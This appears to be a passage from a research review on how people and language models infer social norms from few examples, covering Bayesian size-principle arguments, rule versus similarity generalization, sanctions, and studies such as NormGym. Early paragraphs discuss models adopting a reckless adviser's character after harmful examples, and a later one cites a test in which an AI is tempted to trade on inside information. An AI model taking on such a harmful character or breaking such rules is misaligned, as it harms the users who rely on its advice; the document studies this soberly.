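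A Bayesian could reach a broad conclusion from such narrow examples, depending on why they are narrow. Suppose an adviser may be careful, reckless about money only, or reckless about everything, with priors of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A careful adviser still answers 1 in 20 money questions recklessly. If someone else chose to ask only about money, the lack of answers on other subjects is no evidence against general recklessness. The probability that the adviser is reckless about everything rises from 0.01 to 0.14 after one reckless answer and 0.45 after two, and approaches 0.5 with more. A learner who thinks that recklessness usually extends across subjects would assign a higher probability.

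The conclusion reverses if the examples are a random sample of the adviser's reckless answers. If a tenth of a generally reckless adviser's bad answers concern money, each example about money reduces the odds that the adviser is generally reckless, rather than reckless only about money, by a factor of ten. Eight examples reduce those odds by a factor of 100 million. Liu and colleagues didn't specify in their prompts how the subject was chosen, so a broad inference about character was not clearly irrational.

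Documents could reasonably lead to a different answer, because they are evidence about their writers and not about the assistant. But Liu and colleagues don't claim to have found such an inference inside the model. They note that ordinary instruction following would also explain why a model gives harmful answers when it is shown harmful examples and asked to continue.

Inferring a character is also different from adopting it. Someone who meets a reckless adviser can predict the adviser's next answer without becoming reckless. A model trained only to predict text lacks this separation because its prediction is what it writes, but safety training may add it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may have inferred the same character as Gemini without adopting it. Researchers could check by asking each model to predict how the adviser in the examples would answer an unrelated question. If the models' predictions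 agreed but their own answers did not, the models would differ in whether they adopted the character, not in how broadly they generalized.

### The missing moral comparison

No published experiment seems to have given language models the invented rules that Nichols and colleagues, or Ayars and Nichols, used with people. The nearest work includes *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which gave models cases in which someone breaks a familiar rule, such as the rule against cutting in line, and asked whether breaking it was permissible. The models had already learned these rules, so the task tested whether they could recognize exceptions, not whether they could learn a norm.

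CogGym also includes experiments on moral judgments about matters such as blame and whether an act is permissible. When Wu and colleagues reran one of these experiments with 35 new people, the new participants' average answers accounted for 86% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows a real gap between a model's moral judgments and people's, but not how far either would extend a rule just learned from three violations.

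### A test of norm breadth

Researchers could use the workshop example to make the missing comparison. People and models would read about the same eight tools and the same 24 kinds of event, and learn that the members have a rule about taking tools outside. They would then see one to four violations, each with someone carrying a different power tool outside. Finally, they would estimate the probability that the rule forbids carrying a hand saw outside, and the probability that it forbids leaving someone else's drill in the yard.

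For strong sampling, half of them would read that a member wrote each kind of forbidden event on its own slip of paper, put the slips in a box and drew the examples from it, returning each slip before drawing again. For weak sampling, the other half would read that a visitor who wanted to borrow power tools asked about carrying each one out, and that the members answered "forbidden" every time. Both halves would see the same examples and verdicts.

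Another change would vary the size of the rules but keep the same examples. Adding 16 hand tools to the workshop would bring the total to 24 tools, so the rule against carrying out any tool would cover 24 kinds of event instead of 8, and the widest rule would cover 72 instead of 24. A hand saw would look as much like a drill as before, but with equal priors, the probability that carrying out the saw is forbidden after one draw from the box would fall from 0.40 to 0.18.

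The table gives the predictions for the hand saw.

| How the learner judges | One to four violations drawn from the box | The visitor's questions | 16 more hand tools, after one draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighs rules by size, with equal priors | Falls from 0.40 to 0.06 | Stays at 0.67 | 0.18 instead of 0.40 |
| Weighs rules but ignores size | Stays at 0.67 | Stays at 0.67 | No change |
| Always picks the smallest rule | 0 throughout | 0 throughout | No change |
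| Compares the saw with the examples | Rises when the jigsaw appears | Same as with the box | No change |
| Is cautious about everything | High throughout | High throughout | No change |

The test would include acts clearly unrelated to the rule, such as sweeping the floor, to detect general caution. Some people and models should also answer before seeing any violations, so that the researchers can use measured priors instead of equal ones.

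Each person should see only one version. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) describes 12 online word-learning experiments by Lewis and Frank. People generally extended a word less widely after three similar examples than after one, but this effect vanished or even reversed when the three examples came first. Models should likewise get each question in a fresh conversation.

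About 90 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in yes-or-no answers, roughly the difference the island experiment found between the smallest and largest of its two-group versions. Two ways of choosing the examples, two workshop sizes and four numbers of violations make 16 versions, so the experiment would need about 1,440 people.

Running a model many times is not a good substitute for asking many people. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from the same model varied much less than answers from different people. Claude Opus showed only about 10% of the human variation. It would be better to ask both people and models for a probability and, where possible, to read the probabilities the model assigns to "forbidden" and "permitted".

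The researchers should also repeat the test with the three candidate rules written out. If a model narrows only then, it can weigh the rules but doesn't generate them on its own, as may have happened with GPT-4o on numbers. If it narrows equally for the box and for the visitor, it isn't following the size principle, even if its answers about the box match people's. People might well make the same mistake, in which case a model could match them closely and the Bayesian account would be wrong about both.

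The abandoned drill is better than the hand saw for measuring what people and models expect rules to be like. Ayars and Nichols report that one intentional violation is enough for people to infer an act-based rule, so people will probably say that leaving the drill is permitted from the first example onward, whether it came from the box or the visitor. Their answers could then fall very little with further examples, so the hand saw is the better measure of the size principle.

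## Shared principle or surface resemblance

A newcomer who has seen members object to people taking a drill, a sander and a jigsaw out of the workshop can judge the next tool in two ways. In rule-based generalization, the newcomer infers a condition, such as having a motor, and checks only whether the new tool meets it. In similarity-based generalization, the newcomer remembers the earlier cases and judges how much the new tool resembles them. Its size, shape and purpose all affect the judgment, so the verdict can be a matter of degree.

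Judging a case by a shared principle and judging it by surface resemblance usually give the same answer, because things that fall under a rule tend to look alike. They give different answers when someone describes a harmless act in words that usually go with wrongdoing, or cheats in a new way.

### Two ends of one scale

Tenenbaum argues that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum rather than separate abilities. In the Bayesian model, a hypothesis is a set of cases, which can be read as either a candidate rule or a feature the cases share. The learner appears to apply a rule when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and to judge by similarity when the probability is spread across many overlapping hypotheses.

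Which of these happens depends on how much smaller the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples is than its rivals. The rule against carrying out power tools is half the size of the next rule, so it has most of the probability after three random reprimands, and the calculation gives something like a rule. But suppose the members also object to noise late in the evening, and the newcomer sees reprimands for sawing at 9:40, 10:15 and 11:00. The rule might forbid noise until midnight, starting at any half hour from 7:00 to 9:30. These possible rules are much closer in size, so with equal priors and random examples, none has a probability above about 0.40. The same calculation now gives something like a similarity judgment, with the probability that noise is forbidden falling from 0.60 at 9:15 to 0.36 at 8:45, 0.22 at 8:15 and 0.12 at 7:45.

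In the number problem, Tenenbaum also tried a version of the model that leaves out the size of hypotheses and counts the features a new number shares with all the examples. It accounted for 74% of the variation in people's judgments, less than the full model. It worked well after one example but not after several. The version that always picks the smallest rule worked well only when that rule was much smaller than the alternatives.

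Graded verdicts are therefore poor evidence that a learner lacks rules. The learner may have several and be unsure which is right.

### Pulling the two apart in the workshop

A better test uses cases where the rule and the resemblance predict opposite verdicts. Suppose the newcomer knows the verdicts on six of the eight tools.

| Tool | Motor | Size | Kept in | Used for | Carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
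| Drill | Yes | Large | Cabinet | Making holes | Forbidden |
| Sander | Yes | Large | Cabinet | Smoothing | Forbidden |
| Jigsaw | Yes | Large | Cabinet | Cutting | Forbidden |
| Hand saw | No | Large | Cabinet | Cutting | Permitted |
| Screwdriver | No | Small | Drawer | Driving screws | Permitted |
| Chisel | No | Small | Drawer | Carving | Permitted |
| Hand-cranked drill | No | Large | Cabinet | Making holes | ? |
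| Electric engraver | Yes | Small | Drawer | Marking | ? |

The obvious rule that fits is a ban on power tools. This rule permits the hand-cranked drill, though it looks a lot like the forbidden drill, and forbids the engraver, though it looks more like a screwdriver.

A common similarity model gives a different answer. Write s(y, x) for the similarity between a new case y and a stored case x. The model then predicts

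p(y is forbidden) = Σ s(y, x) over the forbidden cases / Σ s(y, x) over all stored cases

Suppose the similarity between two tools starts at 1 and is divided by three for each of the four features on which they differ. The hand-cranked drill differs from the drill only in having no motor, so their similarity is 1/3. Adding up the similarities to the other tools as well gives a probability of 0.58 that carrying out the hand-cranked drill is forbidden and 0.32 for the engraver, whereas the rule gives 0 for the hand-cranked drill and 1 for the engraver.

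Without the hand saw, a rule against carrying out large tools would also fit the verdicts. That rule would forbid the hand-cranked drill and permit the engraver, so a learner who had inferred it would give the same answers as one who went by resemblance. A researcher has to exclude such rival rules before concluding anything from the two test cases.

A similarity model can also imitate a rule. If similarity drops almost to zero when one item has a motor and the other doesn't, and no other difference counts, the model classifies items the same way as the rule against power tools. So it helps to measure separately which features a learner picks up and how it uses them. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) does this with a test based on experiments from cognitive psychology. In that test, standard neural networks picked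 up some features more readily than others, and generalized from stored cases rather than by rules.

Language models seem to be different. According to *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), transformers trained on artificial data generalized from examples in the prompt almost entirely by resemblance. A pretrained language model relied much more on rules when given such examples, and larger models did so even more. The paper suggests that training on natural language makes a model more rule-based, perhaps because language builds so many meanings by combining the same parts. If that is right, current models should do well on the hand-cranked drill and the engraver, at least when the features are laid out as clearly as in the table.

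### A hidden norm in a debate

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models could find an arbitrary norm in a stream of ordinary messages where, as in real communities, nobody lists the features that might matter. Two GPT-5-nano models that had been given the norm discussed exam questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, that had not. The 48 norms included putting a dagger symbol in every message, writing exactly three paragraphs and replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok". The newcomer received the others' answers and reasoning if its message followed the norm, and only "No response." if it didn't. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first, then took part increasingly often.

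When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions, it rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A memory-only version that used Claude Sonnet was also largely unable to follow norms. But the prompt in this condition never mentioned a norm. It told the newcomer to debate with the others and to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if they stopped engaging. The failure shows that the models didn't recognize the silence as a penalty for how they wrote. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't have found the norm if they had looked for one.

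Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before the others saw them. They tried four versions of this "normative module":

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past discussions.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm is, and combines these estimates into a rule.
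- Contrastive compares messages from the established members with the newcomer's rejected ones.

Direct Edit followed the norms best, at 61% on average, although its prompt didn't mention norms either. How often Infer + Edit followed the norm depended heavily on the model, from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Stating a rule helps only if the rule is right. But a model that imitates everything about the accepted messages will satisfy many norms without identifying them.

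The modules' success also depended on details unrelated to the norm's form. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of beginning each message with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" only 2% of the time. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because each norm had its own series of discussions, but a learner that had learned to "begin with the invented word" should still have followed both norms about equally often.

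### Copying habits that nobody enforced

Wynn and colleagues next gave the established members extra habits that weren't part of the norm, such as adding a star or using the word "velmish". Nobody responded with silence when a newcomer left these out. The modules copied the habits anyway, and those that followed the norm better copied more. The Theory of Mind and Contrastive modules, whose prompts direct attention to the penalties, copied somewhat less.

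Whether this is a mistake depends on which messages the modules received. Suppose the norm is to include a lightning symbol, and only 1% of the messages that meet it also include a star. By the size principle, each accepted message with both symbols favors the rule "include a lightning symbol and a star" over "include a lightning symbol" by 100 to 1. Three such messages shift the odds by a factor of a million. A learner who assumes strong sampling should therefore add to the rule every unusual feature that all the accepted messages share. A single accepted message without a star eliminates the stricter rule.

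Such messages probably existed. Wynn and colleagues describe the habits as belonging to individual members. For instance, one wrote in lowercase and another used a lot of exclamation marks. One member's messages would then usually lack the other's habit, and both members continued to take part. But Wynn and colleagues don't report how often each habit appeared. One of their examples had three extra habits and only two members, so at least one member had more than one habit, or they shared some. If both members used a star in nearly every message, copying it was a reasonable inference.

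Direct Edit was instructed to make each message consistent with the patterns in earlier ones, so it was following its instructions when it copied the habits. Theory of Mind was instructed to look for features present in every message from the established members. If the habits belonged to individual members, it broke that instruction by copying them, so its copying is better evidence of a real weakness than Direct Edit's.

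Copying can also be sensible when the learner doubts that a habit is required. If p is the probability that the habit is part of the norm, b is the value of the others' help, and c is the effort of following the habit, measured on the same scale, copying is worthwhile whenever p × b is greater than c. Adding a star takes almost no effort, so even a 1% chance that it matters could justify it. An observer can't tell from the newcomer's messages alone whether the newcomer is being cautious in this way or mistakenly believes the star is required.

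Some of the rules that the modules wrote down show false beliefs about what the group requires. For a norm that required only a lightning symbol, one module wrote that every response must contain the lightning symbol, a star, "side" and "velmish". In another case the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module wrote that responses must contain "velmish" and left out the star. A few examples can't show how common these false beliefs were.

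The newcomer could have found out by leaving out the star, keeping the lightning symbol, and seeing whether the others still answered. None of the modules' prompts suggested such an experiment. Wynn and colleagues propose building systems that check whether the group would have penalized a message that lacked a particular behavior.

### When copying is costly

If models copy habits only as an easy precaution, they should stop when the habits become burdensome. Wynn and colleagues tested this with habits such as opening each message with a sonnet or laying out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They set a limit of 200 words and told both the newcomer and the modules about it. A sonnet would use roughly half of the limit.

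Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model Wynn and colleagues used for the modules. They conclude that the models continued to copy indiscriminately. The drop was largest for the modules that had copied most before, which fits this explanation.

But their results for this test give accuracy and norm-following, not how often the models copied the habits that used up the word limit. Norm-following could also have fallen because a dagger symbol is harder to notice among sonnets and historical timelines. Any remaining copying would also do more harm under the word limit because it leaves less space for the answer, so a large drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean the models copied often. Reporting how often they copied habits when doing so used up much of the word limit, and when it didn't,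 would answer the question directly.

The newcomer's small size is a less convincing explanation. Gemma-3 4B wrote the drafts and answered the questions, so its size may explain some of the low accuracy, but the false rules came from the separate models that ran the modules. Those models are well behind today's leading ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the best current models would copy as much.

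Children also copy needless acts, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who watches an adult tap a box before opening it will often tap it too. Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that children do this partly because they think it is the proper way to open the box. They also cite a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied needless acts less when doing so had a material cost.

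Children also respond to someone who succeeds without the needless act. In *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, children saw one peer get a reward efficiently and another add irrelevant actions. They rarely copied the irrelevant actions, whichever peer stayed in the room. They used the efficient peer's success as evidence that those actions were unnecessary, as an accepted message without a star shows that the star is unnecessary. Children began copying the actions after seeing more peers perform them, which the study attributes to conformity.

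This is a real contrast with the modules, but the tasks are not closely matched. A child can see that tapping a box does nothing to open it, but in the debates a lightning symbol is as useless as a star, and only the others' silence distinguishes them. Adults might also copy the star for a while. Nobody has tested whether people in the newcomer's place would be more selective.

### Moral cases with the words changed

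In moral judgment, the equivalent of the hand-cranked drill is an act described in nearly the same words as a wrong but with a different meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, wrote such variants of 30 short scenarios. In one original, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the variant "to shave him". They had 374 people rate either the originals or the variants from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave four language models the same instructions, along with some scenarios that already had ratings.

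On the originals, the models' ratings were almost identical to people's. Changing the meaning affected people much more than the models.

| Who rated | Correlation between originals and variants | Average change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |

On average, people rated working for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6, and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the same two cases were 3.86 and 3.81. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, and this training made little difference.

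This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini relied on familiar wording. The correlations for Llama and Centaur did not differ significantly from people's after a correction for multiple comparisons, though another test showed that both models responded to the changes differently from people. All four models are old, and a current model would be much less likely to miss the word "rightfully". Some variants are also odd, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". A model could have treated the strange wording as an error, despite instructions that it wasn't one.

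A case with the same moral content in different words can help test whether a model relies on a shared principle or on surface resemblance. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) made morally irrelevant changes to 1,000 cases and asked eight models to name the morally relevant features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts mostly stayed the same after superficial edits but were very sensitive to the story's point of view. The effect of point of view is harder to interpret, because a reader has some reason to trust narrators less about their own conduct.

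Keeping the same verdict when the wording changes isn't enough to show that a model has grasped a principle. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly moved even when the meaning changed, so they would probably look stable in a test that changed only the wording. A model also has to change its verdict when the principle changes.

Results are also harder to interpret when the test case may have appeared in a model's training. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a well-known scenario in which an AI system is tempted to trade on inside information. In four models, changing the names of the manager or the traded stock had a fairly weak effect on how often they broke the rule against insider trading, while changing the wording and sentence structure had a strong effect. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule in 27,000 reworded trials. The results don't show whether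 these three models reliably avoid insider trading or learned in training to recognize this published scenario.

Training on moral examples doesn't necessarily teach a model principles either. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) examined which training situations helped fine-tuned models judge a new one, and whether they shared its moral foundation (a broad concern such as care or fairness). It concludes that the models generalized mainly by similarity of meaning. Two situations can share a topic, such as lending money to a friend, but raise different moral issues.

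The study that separates wording from content most carefully is *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). The researchers built 227 pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed by another standard, such as etiquette or prudence, and others only in how good a thing or situation was. The researchers gave all the pairs to 14 open models, with and without the word "morally" at the end.

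Liga and colleagues then examined two kinds of internal component that an earlier search had linked to moral prompts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and learned features, which are patterns that a separate tool extracts from a model's internal state. The attention heads contributed about equally to moral verdicts and to verdicts about other norms, and they mattered even when the prompt didn't include the word "morally". The learned features mostly responded to that word, so a researcher who had used only prompts containing it could have concluded wrongly that the features represented a moral concept.

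The models still had information about the kind of norm involved. When asked which standard applied to a phrase, they gave the highest probability to the human raters' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts. Their moral verdicts therefore depended on more than a cue word, although the components that produced them also handle rudeness and imprudence. The largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters, and all of them judged by norms learned in training.

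None of these experiments varies wording and principle separately for a norm that a model has just learned from a few labeled cases. An experiment could do this with an invented norm. Suppose a community condemns three people for praising someone who isn't there, but accepts praise of people who are present and criticism of people who are absent. One test case would repeat a condemned example almost word for word, but put the person being praised in the room. Another would describe someone leaving a five-star review for a baker in another town. A learner who had learned the principle would permit the first and condemn the second, while one who relied on wording would probably do the opposite.

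## Learning from other people's conduct and from sanctions

Nobody says whether most acts are allowed. In a week when the newcomer to the workshop hears three reprimands, dozens of people may carry things through the door without comment. A sanction is a visible penalty or exclusion that follows a violation, and a learner can draw conclusions from its absence as well as its presence.

Suppose the members penalize 80% of violations and nothing else. Someone who carries a hand saw out then goes unpenalized 20% of the time if a rule forbids it, and always if no rule does. Each unpenalized case therefore multiplies the odds of any rule that forbids taking the saw, compared with one that permits it, by 0.2.

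The newcomer who asked about borrowing three power tools heard "forbidden" each time and still gives each of the three workshop rules a probability of one third. For this newcomer, the probability that carrying out a hand saw is forbidden starts at 0.667. It drops to 0.286 after someone carries one out unpunished, to 0.074 after this happens twice and to 0.016 after three times. Three unpunished cases are nearly as informative as an explicit "that's fine", which would have settled the question at once.

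Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, split the penalty rate into two parts, because members can't object to what they don't see. An unpunished violation then multiplies the odds by

1 − p(someone notices) × p(that person penalizes it)

This matters for omissions. If the members notice only a tenth of the cases in which someone leaves another person's drill in the yard, and penalize 80% of those, each unpunished case multiplies the odds on the widest rule by 0.92. About 19 such cases lower the odds as much as one unpunished case involving a hand saw. A learner can therefore quickly rule out a ban on acts that people would notice, but may need a long period without enforcement to rule out a ban on letting things happen.

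Penalties are stronger evidence, though not conclusive, since people sometimes scold others for private reasons. If such scolding follows 1% of acts, a penalty raises the odds that a rule forbids the act about 80-fold. Three unpunished acts of the same kind slightly more than cancel that increase. As Wynn and colleagues note, a penalty often doesn't show which rule the person broke, so it raises the probability of every rule that the act violates.

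Compliance is evidence too, but usually weaker. Suppose the workshop has four equally convenient doors, and a possible rule forbids using two of them. If members comply with rules 99% of the time, seeing someone leave by a permitted door roughly doubles the odds that the rule exists. If the rule forbade only one door, the odds would rise by only a third. By the size principle, the fewer acts a rule permits, the more each compliant act supports it.

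Cranefield and colleagues tested the combined method on a simulated agent that watched others move through a network of 35 states. They varied how often the others broke the norms, from almost never to whenever they could. After 20 observations, 57% to 67% of the plans the agent chose complied with the norms, and it found 74% to 96% of the compliant plans. Two earlier methods, one that relied on sanctions and one that assumed nearly everyone complied, found at most about 5% of the compliant plans. The agent always followed its 18 or so most probable norms, even ones that were probably false, so these figures describe a learner more cautious than an ideal one.

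### What people infer when nobody objects

People's judgments change in the directions these calculations predict. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told 200 people about Bailey, who leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who sees it and either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. A second story was about littering. People thought a norm was less likely to exist after learning that someone had broken it, but their estimates rose again if an onlooker then objected.

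A person who returns a tray might be obeying a norm or might just like a tidy table. Tan and Ong's models include both causes, and treat desires as individual but norms as shared. Ten people each returning a tray are therefore better evidence of a norm than one person doing it ten times.

Some participants supplied the priors and likelihoods, and the models used them to predict other participants' conclusions. This is a much fairer test than choosing priors afterward to fit the answers. The predictions correlated with people's average judgments at 0.83 to 0.98, depending on the model and the story. But each story yielded only eight average judgments, and in the tray story a model without norms reached 0.94. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norms existed. The results are good evidence that people's inferences move in the direction the models predict, but weak evidence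 that they follow the exact calculation.

When an authority doesn't punish an act, this can also change what people think of the authority. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) had 358 people read about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and punishes it harshly, mildly or not at all. People judged the act less wrong when the authority did nothing, especially if they had read that this authority cared about justice. But if they already believed the act was wrong, they mostly concluded from the lack of punishment that the authority was biased in the offender's favor.

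A learner who is unsure how strict the members are should make a similar adjustment. The table gives the probability that carrying a hand saw out is forbidden, first for a newcomer who knows the penalty rate and then for one who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 80% or 10%.

| Hand saws carried out without objection | Penalty rate known to be 80% | Penalty rate either 80% or 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
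| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.424 |

After three silences, the second newcomer still thinks a ban is fairly likely, but is 99% sure that the members hardly enforce it if it exists. So a learner who keeps believing in a rule after seeing violations go unpunished isn't necessarily ignoring that evidence. A researcher has to know what the learner believes about enforcement to show that the learner is ignoring it.

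### Artificial agents that assume shared rules

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes agents that learn norms without any sanctions. The agents live in a simulated orchard, where they gather apples and lose a little reward for each action. Apples grow back more slowly when the agents strip an area bare or let the nearby river get dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from someone else's territory and one that requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty.

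A newcomer considers 68 candidate norms and gives each a prior probability of 0.05. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own rewards, all follow the same norms and know those norms for certain. If one of them passes up something it would obviously want, norms that would explain this become more likely.

In a simplified version of their calculation, an agent chooses between taking a neighbor's apple, worth 1, and walking past, worth 0. It picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the option's value. Without a norm, it walks past 27% of the time. A norm subtracts 1 from the value of taking the apple, so the agent then walks past 50% of the time. Seeing an agent walk past once therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. Ten such observations raise the norm's probability from 0.05 to about 0.96, which is above the 0.95 at which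 the newcomer starts following a norm.

Most of the five norms reached high probability within 300 steps, while earlier agents that learned by trial and error needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed, and the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed. At the end, its average confidence in the duty was only 0.4.

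The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody held. By step 300 it had adopted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. Some of the false ones came from coincidental patterns in behavior. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone moving about while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred a ban on doing so.

Others came from a shortcut in the calculation, not from Bayes' rule itself. The probabilities of the three workshop rules must add up to 1, so evidence for one is evidence against the others. Oldenburg and Tan's agents instead update each norm separately, as if it were the only one, because considering every combination of 68 norms would take far too long. One observation can then raise the probability of several overlapping norms, even though any one of them would explain it.

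Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms outlast the agents that hold them. Six agents aged and died, and a newcomer that knew no norms replaced each one. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a newcomer could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Every ten steps, the agents also used their current beliefs to pick a new set of norms to follow, and they often dropped a duty before finishing it.

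In a final experiment, three agents started with no norms and came to agree on some. When one agent tried out a possible norm, the others took its behavior as evidence that the norm existed. Many of the norms they agreed on were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Because the agents treated one another's guesses as knowledge, their agreement was not evidence that any of them had been right.

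These simulations don't explain why an agent would want to comply, because Oldenburg and Tan gave agents a built-in penalty for breaking any norm they believe in. The agents therefore needed only evidence of a norm to follow it, though Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions normally provide both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply.

### NormGym

Language models face a harder version of the newcomer's problem in NormGym because they get no list of candidate norms. Li and colleagues place the model in a grid-like café with other simulated customers, whose orange, green or blue shirts mark their social group. The model has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one square or waits. Anyone who breaks the hidden norm gets a red X for one step and loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal.

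The 50 norms fall into four families:

- access (12 norms), such as leaving only through the left door
- procedure (11), such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- coordination (16), such as queuing in a zigzag
- allocation (11), such as a different exit for each shirt color

The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it records its best guess and a confidence level. One of the other customers ignores the norm, so the model has violations to observe. Li and colleagues then hold the final guess fixed and test the model in six new situations, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't encountered, such as a library or bank. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without violating the norm.

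The table gives joint success in new situations in the café.

| Who was tested | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
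| Best person on each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. In the unfamiliar places, Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%, so most of what they had learned wasn't tied to the café's layout.

In the bottom row, Li and colleagues report the best human attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, and the figure shows that they could.

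A conventional learning system that had no language and learned each norm from scratch reached only 8.0% or 12.7% joint success, depending on its design, even after a million steps. It waited on more than half of the test steps. Without the penalties, it reached nearly all its goals in the café but broke the norms. The penalties seem to have discouraged movement in general without teaching the system which moves were allowed.

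### Whose violations the models learned from

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how well every guess matched the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models kept breaking norms and getting penalized. Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after other customers' violations, and hardly at all after compliant acts.

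An ideal learner would also show some of this difference. A model usually breaks a norm because it currently guesses that the move is allowed, so its own penalties nearly always contradict its guess. It may already expect another customer's penalty, and then it has little to revise. Seeing others comply also tends to teach it little, because most compliant moves fit most guesses. The averages alone therefore don't show that the models undervalued what they saw others do.

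In a case that is harder to justify, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody may move within six squares of a customer from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other customers made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept this rule until its own move received a red X at step 96. NormGym penalizes every violation, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the rule. Even a learner that assumed 95% of violations went unpunished should have cut the odds of the rule by a factor of about 7,000 after all 173 moves.

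The models' final guesses also included restrictions that they could have ruled out by noticing which conduct went unpunished. For example, Claude Opus 5 correctly described one bent queue but added an exit route and areas to keep out of. Such additions made up 43% of the separate rules in its final guesses. It still scored highest, perhaps because an unnecessary restriction does no harm unless it blocks the way to a goal.

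To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded merely by imitating others, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had handled perfectly and gave every other customer an extra habit, such as pausing after each move. Nobody was penalized for lacking the habit. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and did worse on two that closed a door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queuing and right of way.

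This is a better result than the indiscriminate copying in the debates that Wynn and colleagues ran, but the test used only norms that were already easy for the model. The model could also learn from its own conduct, because each time it moved twice in a row without a penalty, it had direct evidence that the pause wasn't required.

### Training on other norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. Training it to judge whether another customer's move broke the norm raised accuracy on that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but joint success in the full simulation stayed at 0%. Training it both to judge others' moves and to choose its own produced the best result, with success in 7 of 51 test episodes (13.7%).

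Even after training, the model's guesses barely changed when it watched other customers. In the judging exercise, the model was given a history of moves and penalties and had to judge one move. In the simulation, it had to notice the relevant moves, form a guess and act on it for many steps. The model may have learned to use evidence it was given, but not to collect it. Because the model is so small, this result is weak evidence about what the same training would do for a leading model.

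### Evidence the models could not easily see

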